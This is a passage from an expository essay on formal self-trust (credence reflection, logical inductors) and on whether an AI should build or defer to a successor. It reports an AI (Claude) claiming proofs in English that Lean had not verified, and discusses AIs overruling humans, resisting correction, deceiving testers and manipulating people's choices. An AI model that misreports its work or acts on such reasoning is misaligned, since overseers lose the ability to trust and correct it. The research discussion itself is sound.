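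Betting arguments for coherence have trouble here too, because any credence in H leads to a sure loss. If the agent's credence is 0.5 or more, H is false, and a bookie can sell the agent a losing ticket. If it is lower, H is true, and the bookie can buy a winning ticket from the agent for less than it pays out. Since every credence leads to a loss, the loss can't show that a particular one is irrational. Campbell-Moore concludes that the agent shouldn't bet at the odds its credences suggest.

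Caie's example still shows that the accuracy arguments for self-trust depend on the assumption that a later credence doesn't change the truth of the claim it is about. When the credence does change that truth, the successor with the most accurate beliefs may not be the one that reasoned best.

### Deference to one's own credences

In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) state axioms for probability instead of constructing particular probabilities. "Typefree" means that the probabilities also apply to sentences about probability. Their basic system has the usual laws of probability for finitely many cases, and a rule that if the system proves A, it also proves that A has probability 1. The system proves nothing new about arithmetic, and all of its theorems can be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

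Even this modest system can't consistently include the axiom "if I am certain of A, I am certain that I am certain of A", though it can include the converse, "if I am certain that I am certain of A, I am certain of A". It also can't consistently include the axiom that everything it proves has probability 1, although its rule guarantees probability 1 for each sentence it proves.

Adding countable additivity as an axiom doesn't solve the button problem. The stronger system is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning it proves that some whole number has a certain property and also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction.

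They also show that the basic system contradicts credence reflection applied to one's present self, on which my credence in A, given that my credence in A is r, should be r. Van Fraassen thought this version uncontroversial. They conclude that the result is also a problem for his original principle, because an agent may have the same credences tomorrow as today.

Alice's case shows the problem even if her credences change. Suppose she knows today that the boss will decide tomorrow based on her credence then. Her credence today that she will be promoted should be 0 given that tomorrow's credence will be 0.7, and 1 given that it will be 0.3. Credence reflection would require 0.7 and 0.3, and it fails in the same way for every other value. Total Trust also fails, because learning that tomorrow's credence will be at least 0.5 should lower today's credence to 0.

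This doesn't contradict Briggs's proof that agents who expect to learn properly satisfy credence reflection. The proof assumes that the agent is coherent and knows its own credences, and no agent can meet both conditions for a sentence like H. The exception covers only claims whose truth depends on the agent's credence in them, which excludes claims about, say, a distant digit of pi. For the claims it does cover, a reasoner that computes its credences step by step can stay slightly unsure which side of the threshold it will end up on. Logical inductors handle such sentences this way.

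## Logical induction: learning to trust later computation

The theorems about credence reflection and Total Trust assume a logically omniscient reasoner, so they don't settle whether an agent should rely on what it will believe after an hour of calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues proved similar theorems for reasoners that are still working out what follows from what they know. They replaced coherence with a weaker requirement, that nobody with limited computing power can keep making money by betting against the reasoner's credences.

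### A market in mathematical claims

Imagine a market that sells shares in every sentence of arithmetic. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that would buy or sell at 30 cents has, in effect, a credence of 0.3. The market opens every day, forever. P_n(A) is the price of A on day n, which is also the reasoner's credence in A that day. A slow theorem prover publishes more theorems each day. On day n, for example, it might publish every sentence that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove in n characters or fewer.

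A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. Traders have to obey two rules:

- They run in polynomial time, so the time a trader takes on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
- Their trades respond continuously to prices. A trader can't buy a whole share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at 50 cents or more. It has to buy less and less as the price approaches 50.

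On any given day most sentences are still undecided, so the value of a trader's shares depends on how those sentences turn out. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed level under any of these labellings but rises without limit under some of them. A logical inductor is a market that no trader exploits.

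Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. Once the prover has published the theorem, the trader gains 50 cents a day at no risk, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. When the prover publishes "A or B", these shares become worth at least $10 on every remaining labelling.

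The criterion is weaker than the requirement that an agent avoid Dutch books. A bookie who has worked out a distant digit of pi can still make a guaranteed profit from a reasoner that hasn't, but only once. To exploit a logical inductor, a trader would have to keep finding such wins forever, and do so in polynomial time.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a program that produces such prices. Its main difficulty is circular, because today's prices have to leave the traders no profit, but what the traders do today depends on those prices.

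We start with a single trader, whose strategy gives an amount of each sentence to buy or sell at any list of prices. We adjust each price by adding the amount the trader would buy or subtracting the amount it would sell, then cut off the result at 0 and 1. For example, if the trader would buy 0.2 shares at 40 cents, the adjusted price is 60 cents. The adjustment is continuous because the trader's strategy is, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, and it can't make money from either.

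The program searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to this fixed point that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The trader gains less than $1 in total over all days.

The program handles all the traders at once by combining them into one. On day n, it runs the first n traders from a list that eventually includes every polynomial-time trader. It scales down any trade that would exceed a trader's budget and gives less weight to traders further down the list, which keeps the total possible loss finite. If any one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, since an unlimited profit remains unlimited after scaling. The prices prevent the combined trader from exploiting the market, so no single trader can exploit it either.

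The 2013 draft on probabilistic truth predicates also relied on a fixed-point theorem, but no program can compute the probabilities that the draft describes. The logical induction algorithm can compute its prices because it sets only finitely many each day and needs only an approximate fixed point.

### Learning ahead of the prover

A logical inductor's prices can be accurate long before the claims they apply to are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this in PA for a particular input is to run the program on it. Consider a trader that on day n buys a share in the claim "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" if the price is below a fixed threshold under $1, such as 99 cents. Every share it buys will eventually be worth $1. If the price were below the threshold infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market, so the price of the nth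 claim on day n must tend to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the others.

When efficient traders can't find any pattern in a sequence of statements, the price settles at the frequency with which the statements are true. For example, the price of "this digit of pi is a 7" tends to 10 cents if the digits lie at positions that grow too fast for the traders to compute them in time. But a polynomial-time trader can calculate the nth digit by day n, so the inductor's prices for those digits have to tend to the right answers.

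### A sentence about its own price

PA can describe the inductor's program, so some sentences are about the inductor's own prices. By the introspection theorem, if the price of A on day n lies between a and b by at least a small margin, the inductor is almost certain on that same day that the price is in that range. If the price lies outside the range by at least a small margin, the inductor is almost certain that it is not in the range. The margins and the remaining doubt shrink to zero as n grows.

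For each day n, let C_n be a sentence equivalent to "the price of C_n on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were noticeably below 80 cents on infinitely many days, C_n would be true on all of them, and a trader could keep buying $1 shares for less than 80 cents. If the price were noticeably above 80 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could keep selling worthless shares for more than 80 cents. So the price tends to 80 cents.

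Each C_n is still either true or false, depending on which side of 80 cents its price falls. But the price is so close to 80 cents that continuous traders barely react to the difference, and they can't find a profitable pattern in which prices fall on which side. The proportion of true sentences so far keeps returning to about 80%, so the price is a reasonable credence as well as a stable one.

### Four theorems about later credences

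The self-trust theorems compare the inductor's credences on day n with its credences on a later day f(n), such as n + 1, n² or 2^n. The function f is a deferral function, which means that f(n) > n for every n and that f(n) can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). This time limit lets a trader that opened a position on day n recognize day f(n) when it arrives.

The inductor must also estimate quantities, such as its own future prices. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, consider a bundle of n shares, each of which pays 1/n dollars if X is above a certain threshold. The thresholds are 0, 1/n, 2/n, and so on up to (n-1)/n. The bundle pays approximately X dollars, and its price on day n is the inductor's estimate of X, written E_n(X).

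Each theorem is about a sequence of claims A_1, A_2, … or quantities X_1, X_2, … that a program can write out in polynomial time. The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides tends to 0 as n grows.

The first theorem is called expected future expectations:

E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n(E_{f(n)}(X_n))

The inductor's estimate of a quantity today is the same as the estimate it expects to have later. It never settles into a low estimate that it expects to raise later.

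The next theorem, no expected net update, applies this to credences:

P_n(A_n) ≈ E_n(P_{f(n)}(A_n))

Someone about to take the pill that creates certainty at random can satisfy this rule too, so it isn't enough for trust.

The third theorem rules out the pill. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on prices up to day f(n). Then:

E_n(X_n × w) ≈ E_n(E_{f(n)}(X_n) × w)

The weight lets us single out some of the possible later prices. In the pill example, the agent has a credence of 0.3 in A and will become certain of A with probability 0.3, whether or not A is true. Let w be 1 if the agent becomes certain and 0 otherwise, and let X be 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise. The left side is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the right side is 0.3, so the agent violates the theorem.

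If w selects the cases where the later credence in A_n lies between 0.94 and 0.96, tapering off just outside that range, the theorem implies that the inductor's credence in A_n today, given such a later credence, is also about 0.95. This is credence reflection, with a small margin, for a reasoner that hasn't yet worked out which statements follow from which.

The self-trust theorem uses a threshold instead of a range. To keep everything continuous, Garrabrant and colleagues smooth the threshold with this function, where δ is a small positive number:

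| Later credence x | Ind_δ(x > p) |
|---|---|
| At most p | 0 |
| Between p and p + δ | (x − p)/δ |
| Above p + δ | 1 |

If p is 0.95 and δ is 0.01, for example, a later credence of 0.954 counts as 0.4 of a case above the threshold. Write S for Ind_δ(P_{f(n)}(A_n) > p), and 1(A_n) for the quantity that is 1 if A_n is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is

E_n(1(A_n) × S) ≳ p × E_n(S)

where ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that tends to 0. Dividing both sides by E_n(S) gives the rough version: given that the inductor's later credence in A_n will be above p, its credence now is at least p. Total Trust has the same form.

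### Doubtful now, confident later

Suppose the inductor's credence in A_n is 0.1 today, and it thinks there is an 8% chance that its credence on day f(n) will be above 0.95. According to the theorem, if it learned now that its later credence would be above 0.95, its current credence should rise from 0.1 to at least about 0.95.

The two opinions are compatible. The 8% of cases in which the inductor becomes confident account for at least 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076 of its present credence of 0.1. That leaves at most 0.024 for the other 92%, so if it learned that it would not become confident, its credence would fall to about 0.026 or less. The inductor also can't assign a probability of more than 0.1/0.95, or about 10.5%, to later having a credence above 0.95.

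If the inductor's prices violated the theorem, a trader could profit with two tickets. (This example ignores the smoothing for now.) Ticket 1 pays $1 if A_n is true and the later price of A_n is above 95 cents. Ticket 2 pays 95 cents if the later price is above 95 cents, whether or not A_n is true. Ticket 2 costs 0.08 × 95 = 7.6 cents, and the theorem implies that Ticket 1 should cost at least about as much. If Ticket 1 costs only 5 cents, the trader can buy it, sell Ticket 2, and keep the 2.6-cent difference.

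If the later price is 95 cents or less, both tickets are worthless, and the trader keeps its 2.6 cents. If the price is higher, Ticket 1 pays the same as an ordinary share in A_n. The trader then sells a share in A_n for more than 95 cents and uses the money to pay what it owes on Ticket 2. It doesn't need to know whether A_n is true. If mispricing like this occurred infinitely often, the trader could repeat the trade forever, keeping only a few positions open at a time to limit its risk. Its profits would grow without limit, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

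The trader plans to sell a share on day f(n) if the price is above 95 cents and not otherwise. The rules forbid this plan because it responds discontinuously to the price. Smoothed tickets make the plan legal by having the trader sell only a fraction of a share when the price is just above the threshold. The theorem would be false without this smoothing.

### Why the threshold has to be blurred

Let B_n be a sentence equivalent to "on day f(n), the price of B_n will be below 50 cents". The same argument as for C_n shows that its price on day f(n) tends to 50 cents. By the "no expected net update" property, its price today also tends to 50 cents. So the inductor is about 50% confident today that the later price will be below 50 cents.

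The self-trust theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. It would require the inductor's credence in "B_n is true and its later price is at least 50 cents" to be at least about 0.25, which is half its credence that the later price will be at least 50 cents. But PA can prove that B_n is false whenever its later price is at least 50 cents, so the inductor's credence that both hold tends to 0.

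We also wouldn't want this principle to be true. Suppose a reasoner knows that B_n is false if its later price reaches 50 cents. On learning that the price will reach 50 cents, the reasoner should have no confidence in B_n. A principle that required a credence of 0.5 would make the reasoner defer to the later price despite having a proof that B_n is false.

The smoothed version avoids this because the later credence exceeds 0.5 by at most a tiny fraction of δ. With a δ of 0.01 and a later credence of 0.500001, S is 0.0001. Both sides of the inequality are close to 0, so it holds. The inductor's current credence in B_n depends on how precisely we describe its later credence. The inductor is nearly certain that B_n is false given that the later credence will be exactly 0.5. Its current credence in B_n is about 0.5 given only that the later credence will be extremely close to 0.5.

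Alice's boss will promote her tomorrow only if her credence in the promotion is below 0.5 at that time. In this case, Alice violates both credence reflection and Total Trust. If she were a logical inductor that had learned how such claims work, she would still be sure of missing the promotion conditional on her credence tomorrow being 0.7, but she would think that credence almost impossible. The self-trust theorem compares two products and never divides by the condition's probability, so a nearly impossible condition can't refute it.

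The same feature weakens the theorem for ordinary claims. Suppose the error in the inequality on some day is 0.001. If the chance of later confidence is 8%, dividing by 0.08 turns the error into 0.0125, and the inductor's conditional credence is still at least 0.9375. If the chance is only 0.1%, the same division gives an error of 1, so the conditional credence could be 0. The theorem therefore gives the least assurance about very surprising changes of mind, when an agent may most need to know whether to believe its later self.

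### Trusting arithmetic for any length of time

A logical inductor also learns to trust the theory behind its theorem prover. If PA is consistent, the inductor's credence on day n that "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1, where f can now be any computable function. In slides on the result, Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's coauthors, mentions the Ackermann function as a possible f. Its values soon become far too large to write out. Each of these claims can be proved in PA by checking every proof of at most f(n) symbols, so the inductor learns them as it learns any other pattern of theorems.

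This isn't impressive by itself, because a program that treated every theory as consistent until someone found a contradiction would do as well. But that program would be wrong about every inconsistent theory until then. If some efficient program can list a sequence of inconsistent theories, however, a logical inductor's credence on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

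An inductor whose prover uses PA can also come to trust stronger theories in this way. If the set theory ZFC is consistent, the inductor becomes confident that ZFC has no contradiction of any computable length. A reasoner limited to proofs in PA could never prove ZFC consistent, but an inductor can treat the fact that no contradiction has been found so far as evidence.

The inductor's credence that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, settles somewhere below 1. Suppose instead that the price of "PA is inconsistent" fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, another for less than 12.5 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. If PA is consistent, it can't disprove "PA is inconsistent", so there is always some labelling on which every share pays $1. The shares would never actually pay out,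 but the trader would still count as exploiting the market, which a logical inductor rules out.

No program can become certain of every true general claim by checking more and more of its instances and also have credences that become coherent in the limit. We might prefer a reasoner that could do both, but this limitation matters little in practice, because an agent will only ever use proofs that somebody can find, and the inductor can trust PA for proofs of any length the agent is likely to encounter.

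### Trusting the credences it would end up with

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting price of a sentence A, written P_∞(A), is what the inductor would believe about A if it could think without limit. The self-trust theorem doesn't cover limiting prices because a deferral function always picks a particular day.

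Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some inductor over PA meets two conditions for every sentence A: PA proves that P_∞(A) exists, and the inductor's estimate of P_∞(A) gets ever closer to its current credence in A.

It is easy to meet the condition on proof alone. The usual argument that prices settle assumes that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. But we can add a clause to the program that sets all prices to 0 forever if the prover ever publishes a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the clause never takes effect, and the prices are the same as before. PA can now prove that prices settle whether or not it is consistent.

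But this inductor doesn't trust its final credences. For example, its price for a trivial truth such as 0 = 0 tends to $1. PA proves that the final price is $1 if PA is consistent and $0 if it isn't, so the inductor's estimate of the final price equals its credence that PA is consistent, which stays below 1. So the inductor becomes almost certain that 0 = 0 but expects to be less certain after infinite thought.

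Garrabrant suggested looking instead at an inductor whose prover adds a sentence only if it is consistent with the earlier ones. A commenter tried to prove that a similar design works, then marked a key step as false and concluded that the construction was probably broken.

### What the theorems leave open on any particular day

All of these results describe what happens as n grows without limit. A logical inductor whose prices are all set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, because traders can win only a limited amount from one bad day, or from any finite number of them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, write that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". The trust is strong in that it extends to every sequence of claims that a program can list efficiently and to extremely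 distant later days. But an agent deciding today whether to rely on one later answer can't tell from the theorem whether its credences are trustworthy yet.

No program can calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to $1. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price was ever too low after the calculated day. If the sentence were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it weren't, its price would settle below $1, so we would eventually see it fall outside one of the margins after the calculated day. A program could therefore decide what PA can prove, which is impossible.

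The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds its prices by trying one list of fractions after another, and it has to simulate more traders every day. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which combines every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simple ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but practical methods that combine many predictors use the same idea.

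A faster version could protect its prices against a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time. The construction still works, but the inductor loses some of its properties. Its prices could contain any mistake that only slower traders can detect, possibly including mistakes about its own later credences. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest choosing a limited subject and a collection of very fast traders, then finding roughly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent. They leave open the empirical question of whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

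A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, including about what to compute. It sets prices for more and more sentences each day, and nobody can direct it to focus on the one that matters. An AI deciding whether to keep its deduction engine needs a credence that the engine will answer correctly, and a logical inductor can provide one. The AI still has to weigh that credence against the time and computation the engine uses, as in Russell and Wefald's theory.

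Using an inductor to choose between actions raises a further difficulty. The agent has to consider what would happen if its program chose an action other than the one it will in fact choose. Once the prover has proved which action the program chooses, "the program chooses the other action" contradicts a theorem of PA, and the inductor's credence in that statement goes to 0. The inductor's credences conditional on the other action may have been reasonable before then, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees this.

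## Does trust in better beliefs justify building a more capable successor?

*Trusting Yourself (Formally)* also asks what an AI would have to believe about its own calibration to invest effort in improving itself. A logical inductor learns to rely on its later credences, but building a successor is a decision, and it takes more than accurate beliefs to make a decision a good one. The argument for building a more capable successor goes like this:

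1. By the agent's present lights, the successor's beliefs will be more accurate than its own.
2. The successor will pursue the same goals.
3. The successor will turn its beliefs into choices well.
4. The gain will exceed the cost and risk of the change.
5. So the agent should build the successor.

Classic arguments for AI risk assume that capable systems with goals will naturally try to improve themselves. Salib (2024) disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that the incentives are more complicated.

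For an agent that maximizes expected utility, premise 4 alone is enough. The first three premises are reasons to expect a gain. The theorems about credence reflection and Total Trust support premise 1 but assume premises 2 and 3.

### More thinking and different thinking

Suppose the AI with the deduction engine can either run its engine for twice as long or replace it with one that works differently. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is relevant only to the first option, because it gives the AI no reason to trust a different program.

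The AI also can't get premise 1 from credence reflection. According to *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013), philosophers generally agree that the principle, read as a claim about the authority of later beliefs, doesn't apply to epistemically imperfect agents. The AI therefore needs evidence about the new engine, such as a proof that its method works or a good record on problems with known answers.

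A good record is weaker evidence if the AI picked the engine because of it. Suppose the AI tests 100 engines on 100 problems each, and every engine has a true accuracy of 70%. The best score will probably be around 81%, just by luck. *Embedded Agency* discusses this effect, known as the optimizer's curse. Testing the winner again on fresh problems would correct for luck. But it wouldn't reveal an engine that fails on problems unlike the tests, or a successor with its own goals that behaves well until the testing is over.

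The AI could also search less hard for the best engine. Suppose it overestimates the engines in some pool by at most 0.01 units on average, and it picks at random from the tenth of the pool that looks best. Even if all the error is in that tenth, it will overestimate its choice by at most 0.1 units on average. *Embedded Agency* calls this quantilization. One drawback for self-modification, the paper notes, is that an agent that quantilizes has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize.

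### When someone else chooses what it sees

More thinking by the same method can also go wrong if someone else controls what the successor thinks about. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer trying to sell you a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can state only true facts but can leave some out.

Suppose there are ten possible markings, and each appears independently on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty boxes. Your credence that there is a diamond is 50%. If you check for one marking yourself and find it, your credence should rise to 60%. But an arguer who mentions a marking whenever there is one will mention one for 99.99% of boxes with diamonds and 99.4% of empty ones, so hearing about a marking from the arguer should raise your credence only to 50.1%.

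Someone who chooses which proofs a reasoner sees can do much more damage. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a reasoner whose credences are computable and coherent for "and", "or" and "not". It never gives a theorem probability 0, and it conditions on each theorem it sees. If it is unsure of a sentence A, a manipulator can push its credence in A as low or as high as they like, using only correct proofs. One version of the argument, due mainly to Garrabrant, goes as follows:

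1. No program can give more than 1/2 to everything Peano arithmetic (PA) proves and less than 1/2 to everything PA refutes. This also applies to the reasoner's credences given A, so there is a theorem T to which it gives at most 1/2, given A.
2. Since T is a theorem, "if A, then T" is a theorem too. The manipulator shows the reasoner a proof of it.
3. Conditioning on "if A, then T" rules out the cases where A is true and T is false. These make up at least half of the reasoner's credence in A and none of its credence in not-A, so the odds of A fall by at least half.

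A reasoner that starts with 50% credence in A will fall to at most 33% after one such theorem, 20% after two and 0.1% after ten. The manipulator can instead raise the credence by using theorems that are unlikely given not-A. This can happen before anyone proves or refutes A, so the reasoner may become almost certain that a theorem is false.

You can correct for a clever arguer's selection of evidence by considering why he told you about a marking. A reasoner could likewise try to predict which proofs a manipulator would choose. But *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches a result suggesting that manipulation remains fairly easy, even for a manipulator without the computing power to find theorems that halve the odds.

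Sam Eisenstat found a better defence, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains. The reasoner imagines that sentences are drawn one at a time at random from a fixed distribution, skipping any that contradict earlier ones. It then conditions on "the fifth sentence drawn was T" instead of on T alone. As long as A is unsettled, it might be drawn next, so the reasoner's credence in A never falls below the chance of drawing A. Its credences also converge to the same values whatever order the proofs come in. But if the chance of drawing A is one in a billion, a manipulator can still do a lot of harm before the reasoner's credence gets that low.

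*All Mathematicians are Trollable* focuses more on the risk that reasoners mislead themselves by how they choose which proofs to look at next. An AI that runs its theorem prover for twice as long should therefore also consider how the prover chooses what to prove. A logical inductor's probabilities eventually settle regardless of the order in which its theorem prover works, but they may be badly wrong when the AI has to decide.

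### Will it want the same things?

Van Fraassen observed in 1995 that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. The story works just as well if the song changes what Ulysses wants instead of what he believes. Suppose he still knows where the rocks are, but would now rather reach the Sirens than live. His earlier self can adopt all of his later beliefs about the sea and still have good reason to tie him to the mast, because knowing the sea better would only help him reach the rocks.

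Smaller differences in goals can also outweigh better information, as in this example adapted from Herrmann and colleagues. You can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8 units, or leave it shut and get nothing. You would open it, since you would expect 2 units on average. An adviser learns one of the two values that aren't in the box. If the adviser shared your goals, you would expect 2.33 units from letting them decide.

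But opening the box also gives the adviser a private gain of 4 or a private loss of 3, and you think these are equally likely. With the private gain, the adviser always opens the box, so you expect 2 units, the same as before. With the private loss, the adviser opens it only after learning that it doesn't contain −5, and you expect 1.83. Delegating is therefore worth 1.92 units on average, less than deciding for yourself.

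The song changes what Ulysses wants only while it lasts, so he will later be glad he was tied up. If a change of values is permanent, no later self will object to it. *Embedded Agency* describes a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Everyone who takes it will endorse having done so, but their endorsement is no reason to take it, because they would give it whether or not the drug was good for them. Their approval is as uninformative as the confidence of someone who has taken the pill that creates certainty at random.

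I don't think this means we should reject every change of values that only the later self endorses. Someone who doesn't care for opera might reasonably take a course that will teach them to love it. They can approve in advance because they value learning to enjoy new things, or because they trust the way the course changes people's tastes. In either case, their present values support the change, and the later self's endorsement adds little.

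A counterpart of credence reflection for values might require you to prefer X to Y now if you know you will prefer X to Y later. This often works when the preference depends on a belief. If you learn that you will prefer the train to the car tomorrow, you can infer that something is probably wrong with the roads. The principle fails for the drug, which changes what people want without giving them any new information.

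In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs describes credence reflection as treating your future selves as experts. For values, this makes sense only if the experts have something to be right about. An agent that is unsure what is worth wanting could treat its later preferences as evidence about that, except when it expects them to be distorted, as by drugs or the Sirens' song. But if its goals are just whatever its utility function specifies, a successor with a different utility function knows nothing more about those goals than the agent does.

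Herrmann and colleagues' theorem about delegating to an agent with different goals resembles credence reflection in form. Its condition is that you agree with the agent's preferences once you learn its beliefs and goals. Rationality doesn't require this condition unless you delegate every decision, so an agent that expects its successor to violate it isn't making a mistake, but shouldn't hand over every decision.

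### Paying for a coin that has already landed

In the threat to retaliate over a broken contract, a predecessor accepts its successor's beliefs but wants to change the successor's choice. Demski and colleagues give a numerical example of this conflict, called counterfactual mugging. Omega, who can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads.

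Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 10 = $45, and refusing is worth nothing. The predecessor therefore wants a successor that will pay. But if the coin lands heads, the successor knows that it can't win the $100 any more. If it chooses the action with the best expected result given what it now knows, it will keep its $10.

The successor's beliefs are correct, and the predecessor would defer to them. Given that the successor will be certain of heads, the predecessor is certain of heads too. The predecessor would still pay up to $45 to make the successor hand over the money.

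This is consistent with the theorem that an agent should be willing to delegate to an expert it totally trusts. Like Good's theorem, that result assumes that the payoff depends only on the act and the state of the world. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's payoff on tails also depends on what it would have done on heads.

Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability a, the policy of paying is worth 50a − 5 dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 50(1 − a). Paying is better whenever a is above 0.55, which is only slightly more accurate than guessing.

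The predecessor has to decide what to build before the flip, when a successor that pays the $10 after heads has a higher expected payoff than one that refuses, even though paying is a pure loss once the coin has landed heads. Updateless decision theory recommends whatever you would have wanted to commit to in advance, so an agent that follows it pays.

However, the successor should still use some of what it learns. In another version from Demski and colleagues, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice flips first. If the coin then lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after the same practice flips. If h is the probability of heads given those flips, the agent should pay when 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, or when h is below 10/11.

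If all the practice flips land heads, the agent reaches this threshold after nine of them:

| Practice flips, all heads | Probability of heads next | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9/10 | $1.00 |
| 9 | 10/11 | $0 |
| 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 |

Now suppose that when the final flip lands tails, Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice flips the agent might have seen. The agent should then pay even after ten heads. This policy costs an average of $10 × 11/12, or about $9.17, each time ten heads come up. But it also makes Omega more likely to pay whenever the final flip lands tails, including after very different practice flips. Since the final flip lands tails half the time overall, this is worth an average of $50 for each time ten heads come up.

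After ten heads, the agent's credence in heads is 11/12 in both versions. It should refuse in the first version and pay in the second, because Omega takes the agent's evidence into account only in the first. So knowing that a successor has accurate credences isn't enough to tell whether it will choose well.

The predecessor can't solve this by imposing whichever policy looks best now, because its own beliefs may be poor. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything, so commitments based on them would be basically arbitrary.

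### What the change might cost

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues assume that self-modifications always work as intended. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and, according to *Understanding Trust project update*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Even a small chance can be enough to rule out a rewrite. If a rewrite gains 5 units when it works and loses 1,000 when it fails, the agent should make it only if the chance of failure is below about 0.5%.

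Agents can estimate many risks by trial and error, but this doesn't work for permanent changes. As Demski and colleagues note, an agent can't learn how good such a change is, because it will never have seen all the consequences. Trial and error also becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since the agent may not survive its first error.

A more capable successor will also have options that its predecessor lacks. Herrmann and colleagues call this reach. In one of their examples, you might face any of three boxes, while an adviser with the same beliefs and goals might face those or two better ones. If every available box is equally likely, you expect 0.67 units and the adviser expects 1.9. With enough reach, it could even be worth delegating to someone who wants to harm you, as long as their worst option is better for you than your best one. Reach makes a successor with the right goals more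 valuable, but it can also add options much worse than any you have now, which makes a successor with the wrong goals more dangerous.

Even if building the successor is better than doing nothing, another plan may be better. The agent could build a successor that only answers questions and make the decisions itself. This would be slower, and the successor might still manipulate the agent, but the agent could stop following the advice if it turned out to be bad.

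### Trust between people and AI systems

The same questions arise when the predecessor and successor are different kinds of mind. Demski and colleagues see AI alignment partly as a question of when people can justifiably trust an AI's decisions. If we build AI systems according to some proposal, will we have reason to regret it? An agent that rewrites itself can at least try to copy its goals into the new version. Premise 2 is harder for people to satisfy, because we can't write down exactly what we want.

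An AI also has to trust people, in the sense of not wanting to change their choices. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it leaves people free to correct it. When someone tries to change it or shut it down, it shouldn't try to stop, encourage or manipulate them.

Premise 1 gives an AI no reason to be corrigible. A very capable AI will probably expect its own beliefs to be more accurate than ours, so if it thinks it shares our goals, it may conclude that it should overrule us. *Seeking Collaborators* proposes studying AI systems that try to do what people want even though the people themselves are unsure what that is. Demski suspects this will offer a clear solution to corrigibility. It would at least give the AI a reason to let us decide for ourselves, since our choices would be evidence about its goal. I am less optimistic, because the AI would lose that reason once it thought it could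 predict our decisions.

Our choices are also poor evidence if the AI has influenced them. *Embedded Agency* compares helping people to helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if you set up the questions the right way. An AI could do this to adults without lying. It could choose which true things to show us, as someone can with the mathematician, or change our values to make them easier to satisfy.

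Demski considers an agent's trust in itself the simpler case, though already difficult. In the current programme, Demski represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and AI progress with another, and asks when one should trust the other.

The argument for the self-trust theorem doesn't carry over to two inductors. It relies on a trader that buys a ticket today and later sells a share at the same inductor's higher price. If the AI's inductor later prices a claim at 95 cents and the human inductor still prices it at 40, a trader in the human market can't sell at 95. It has to wait until someone proves or refutes the claim. The human inductor can learn from settled claims how often the AI's inductor is right, but many moral questions may never be proved or refuted.

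*What comes with cheap math?* describes work on adapting the results about Total Trust to this setting. Claude did much of the mathematics and checked proofs in Lean. The collaborators faced their own problem of trusting an AI, because they several times found big gaps between what Claude had claimed in English and what Lean had verified. A Lean proof guarantees that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they wanted and that the assumptions are realistic.

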